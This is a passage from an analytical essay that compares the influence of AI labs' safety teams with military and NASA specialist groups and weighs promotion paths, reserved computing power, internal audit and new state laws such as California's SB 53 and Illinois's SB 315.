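| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Not applicable | Directors | None | Could dismiss the chief executive | Not applicable | Investors and Microsoft favoured Altman | Reversed within a week |
| OpenAI's safety teams, 2026 | Partial | Interim head under a vice-president | Computing power for monitoring | Advice; a board committee can halt releases | Public support after the break-in | Strong | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
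| Anthropic, 2021–26 | Founders only; otherwise unknown | Co-founder | Unknown | Part in approving releases | Strong | Moderate | Training delayed; promise to pause dropped |
| Google DeepMind, 2024–26 | Unknown | Co-founder | Unknown | A separate forum approves launches | Unknown | Growing | Some added protections; effect on dates unknown |
| Meta's product risk reviewers, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Approval, later mostly automated | Favoured automation | 2019 settlement | Lost much of their role |
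| xAI's safety team, 2025–26 | Hardly any | Unknown | Two or three people | Written framework | Disliked limits on images | Strong, from regulators | Changes came after governments acted |

### Which conditions go with influence

Moffett's bureau, the Special Operations Command, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation all had money, staff or laboratories that other groups could not easily take away, and all four changed what larger organisations did. NASA's safety offices, the assistant secretary and the Superalignment team had no such protection and mostly failed to do so. Influence may partly explain the protected resources, since an organisation will more readily fund a group it already listens to. But that can't explain the special operations budget, which Congress imposed on services that had neglected their special operations units.

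Most of the successes and several of the failures involved outside pressure. Congress backed the naval flyers and Rickover, but it also backed the assistant secretary, and outsiders had criticised NASA's safety organisation for years before *Columbia*. The pressure that worked usually created something the organisation could not quietly undo, such as a separate budget or a rule about who may command a carrier. Otherwise, outsiders demanded a result that anyone could count, as Gates did with drone patrols. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's training delay is the main example of a costly decision made without obvious outside pressure.

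The rank of a group's leader is a poor guide to the group's influence. A co-founder led the Superalignment team, but it still had to ask for chips. Rickover built up his programme while he was a captain, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 while its safety teams had a temporary head.

Formal authority helped when its holder could investigate independently and had enough support to use it. Rickover met both conditions, while NASA's headquarters office could not do its own analysis and OpenAI's directors in 2023 lacked the staff's support. Zico Kolter's committee at OpenAI has done better, though the delays it requested may not have hurt the company much.

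Carrier aviation, special operations and nuclear propulsion all had good career paths and became powerful, but they also had their own resources and supporters in Congress, so these cases don't isolate the effect of promotion. Joint duty comes closest to doing so, because Congress changed the career rules without giving joint officers their own budget. The change improved staffing but had no clear effect on decisions. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers did well without such a career path in the Air Force.

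The top leader's wishes seem to matter most in companies that a founder controls, such as xAI. Rickover is the clearest exception. Many admirals would have been glad to see him go, but Congress and a second employer protected him, and a safety researcher at xAI had neither of those protections.

These comparisons can't isolate a cause. Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and 18 cases can cover at most 18 of them. Many of the entries are also unknown, especially those on promotion in the labs, where the evidence is needed most.

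### How far labs resemble armies

Armies promote almost entirely from within. A captain whose specialty has no future can only change specialty or give up his career, so a blocked path is a serious setback. A safety researcher can often move to another lab within weeks. Labs can also hire senior safety people from outside instead of promoting their own, as Anthropic did with Jan Leike. The promotion path in AI therefore spans the whole industry. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI and later returned as a board member.

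Researchers can leave easily, which gives them bargaining power, especially before they accept an offer, but it also means that labs lose people who might have become sponsors. If Anthropic's founders had been as bound to their employer as naval officers are, they would probably have had to stay at OpenAI and keep arguing. Lab employees also often own shares that gain value when products sell, so even safety staff have a personal stake in launching.

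The timescales are very different too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, the 24 years that Rosen counted for American carrier aviation would cover about 80 releases. Labs promote people much faster than navies do, which helps, but they also rebuild their teams within months. A promotion path needs senior jobs that still exist when junior people are ready for them, and the Superalignment team closed before anyone could have made a career in it.

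A deeper problem is that carriers added to a navy's power, while a safety review can delay a lab's products. Some safety work does help sell models, such as training on human feedback and filtering dangerous requests. If labs mainly promote people who do this work, former safety researchers could fill many senior posts without safety objections carrying any more weight. Counting those researchers would then overstate the influence of the people whose job is to raise safety objections.

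Safety staff also have less settled knowledge to rely on than Rickover's engineers had. The physics of a reactor did not change from one submarine to the next. A tester at a lab may not know how much a bad result matters, and a manager can use that uncertainty to dismiss her concerns however senior she is.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Scholars study carriers because carriers helped win a war, and reporters wrote about Superalignment because its leaders resigned. A specialty that offered excellent career prospects but never mattered would probably not have attracted a book, nor would a safety team that quietly got its way for years. Status may also follow influence, as it did for the American flyers who reached the top posts after carriers had proved effective. A lab that becomes frightened of its own models might listen to its safety team first and promote the team's members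 later. Anyone who studied the lab after that would see high status and influence together and could easily conclude that the status had produced the influence.

### Arguments about working from inside

Some lab researchers argue that safety teams should ask for computing power and staff, because labs grant these more readily than delays. Giving up 5 percent of its chips slows a lab only a little, since many experiments run side by side and the least promising ones can wait, but more chips can't make up for postponing a release by a month. A safety team could therefore leave the release schedule unchanged and still receive far more computing power than any university could offer.

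One objection to this strategy is that a team that never affects the schedule may mainly provide good publicity, and the lab can take its resources back when they become expensive. Superalignment is a difficult case for the strategy because it asked for chips and was refused them. Defenders can answer that OpenAI chose badly by its own standards, since it would have lost less goodwill by making a smaller promise and keeping it.

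Labs accepted delays in 2026, but OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's chief executive himself favoured his company's training delay. In an ordinary month, managers will probably resist a delay more than a request for staff. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence of influence, since the team may just have stopped asking for anything harder to grant.

A more worrying argument is that pursuing status changes what safety researchers want, without anyone having to lie. Someone who wants to stay close to important decisions has a reason to find her employer's plans convincing, and the future of AI is uncertain enough to make many convenient beliefs plausible. She may conclude that a competitor would build the model anyway, or that a careful lab needs to stay ahead. Either belief could be true, but both also help her career.

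Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers developed partly as a step towards supervising more capable systems. Its success in chatbots suggests to them that the researchers talked themselves into product work. Its defenders reply, though nobody can test this, that others would have developed the technique before long and that gradual progress gives society more time to react than a sudden jump later.

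Some researchers inside labs also say that people can disagree with their employer without inventing an elaborate reason for staying. They think people who bend easily to social pressure should work somewhere else. Kokotajlo evidently kept his own opinions at OpenAI, since he left over them. The critics also have incentives, because denouncing the labs can win them admirers.

The experiment by Hoos and colleagues on internal auditors is better evidence than these anecdotes. If safety staff lean towards management's wishes as some of those auditors did, a promotion path would give them more power but make them somewhat less willing to use it. Organisations also rarely reward people for deciding not to build something. Researchers could guard against some of this by writing down, before they join, what would make them object or resign. This would make a later change of mind easier to notice,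 though it wouldn't prevent one.

The strongest criticism is that safety work inside labs does more harm than good. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety methods cannot keep up with increasingly complex models. Ellen also argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies sell those models, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. A serious-looking safety team, in this view, also helps a lab recruit idealistic people and lobby politicians. If Ellen is right, a safety team could win many arguments inside a lab and still do more harm than good.

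80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and advertises some lab jobs, disagreed. It thinks working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even in a role outside safety. Another commenter argued that somebody less concerned about safety would otherwise take the job, and that colleagues could easily dismiss a worried safety specialist but would find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer who builds the models. The second argument is close to Rosen's reason for wanting sponsors from the established branches.

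Ellen answered that looking at one job at a time is misleading. One applicant who refuses an offer changes little, but a community that stopped recommending lab jobs could make many people realise that the work might need restricting. This is a fair point, although it depends on enough people joining in.

The disagreement is mostly about how much harm safety staff prevent and how much they speed up the development of dangerous models, and nobody has measured either. Anthropic's filters did some of both, since they blocked help with weapons and allowed the company to sell a more capable model. Ellen's argument seems strongest against work that a product team would have paid for anyway, and much weaker against testers whose findings can stop a release.

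### Changes a lab could make itself

Labs could count safety work in promotion decisions. The military promotion rules suggest that this would help recruitment, but they don't show that it would change major decisions. To do more than help recruitment, a lab would have to credit well-founded objections that delayed a launch and have someone other than the head of the delayed product judge them, because otherwise it will promote the people whose advice was easy to take.

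Reserved computing power has better evidence behind it, mainly from the special operations budget and, as a negative example, from Superalignment. A useful promise would state the share, the period it covers and who decides how to use it. For example, a lab could give its head of safety 5 percent of the computing power in use each quarter, with no need to ask again. OpenAI's monitoring rule already does something similar for one task.

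The military and NASA cases suggest giving the right to sign off on releases to someone who can run independent tests and whose budget does not come from the product group. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now gives such a person some support by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A safety lead can therefore object that a launch would be illegal as well as unwise. The lab can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

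Direct access to the board has had mixed results. Board oversight worked well in the bank study, but direct access to the top did little to help the assistant secretary, and the auditors in the experiment gave a rosier account to the board's committee than to management. Directors also work part-time and depend on executives for most of their information.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to reduce that dependence. The proposal draws on a common scheme for dividing up work on risk. The people who build products manage the everyday risks, while specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and report to the board on whether the whole arrangement works. If the head of safety reports that a model passed its tests, the auditors would ask whether those tests could have found a problem. They could also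 check whether the lab was following its safety framework, and receive complaints from staff who didn't trust their managers.

Schuett found no sign that the leading labs had an internal audit function. He acknowledges that one would slow things down and that managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors. Very few people know both auditing and AI. The evidence that internal audit would work in a lab is indirect, since it comes from companies where auditors use long-established methods to check finances and computer systems.

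Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models with audits of governance, which examine matters such as who can override a safety objection. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date quickly and can delay releases. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer. Gomez and colleagues also see advantages in an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then control access to its secrets without relying only on its own staff.

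Governance audits would probably be the better starting point for a lab. Auditors could establish how often safety staff asked for a delay, who decided and what happened next. Nearly every lab case lacks these records. The lab would still have to decide whether to let auditors move into product jobs later. The accounting studies suggest that allowing such moves would attract better people but make them less independent, so a rule against joining a team they had recently audited might be a reasonable compromise.

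### What the new state laws add

In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In a passage that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reproduced, they wrote, "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient". Since then, three states have passed laws that give some help to people inside and outside the labs.

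California's SB 53 prohibits labs from punishing employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to certain authorities or people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

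The earlier evidence on whistleblowers suggests that speaking up often damages a career. These rules respond to that problem, but their protection is narrow. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law leaves out contractors, who often test models, and doesn't make clear which employees it covers. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so it may be of little use in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers.

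Incident reporting rules could help safety staff in a different way. OpenAI's safety teams seem to have gained influence after the Hugging Face break-in, and a duty to report makes such events harder to keep secret. SB 53 requires most critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

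How much reporting rules help depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met California's definition, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage. A reporting deadline also helps only if the lab recognises what has happened, which OpenAI at first did not. California keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, so the pressure on labs will come mainly from officials.

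Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws but failed to get them. One draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained, which suggests that Illinois's timetable may be tight.

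The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that auditors must receive all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company publishes. That would only partly solve the problem METR faced at Anthropic, because the public still might not see the evidence the auditor sees. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more.

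The Aerospace Corporation is the best precedent for outside checking, but it had a large staff that checked rockets before launch. A yearly audit at a lab that releases a major model every 110 days would cover about three releases, mostly after they had happened. The lab will also choose and pay its auditor, much as the shuttle programme paid NASA's safety offices, and the auditor may want the contract again the next year.

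Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily. xAI's framework, for example, sets a loose limit on dishonesty. The audits should be more useful at labs where safety staff have already persuaded the company to adopt strict rules, because they would make it harder for managers to ignore those rules before a launch.
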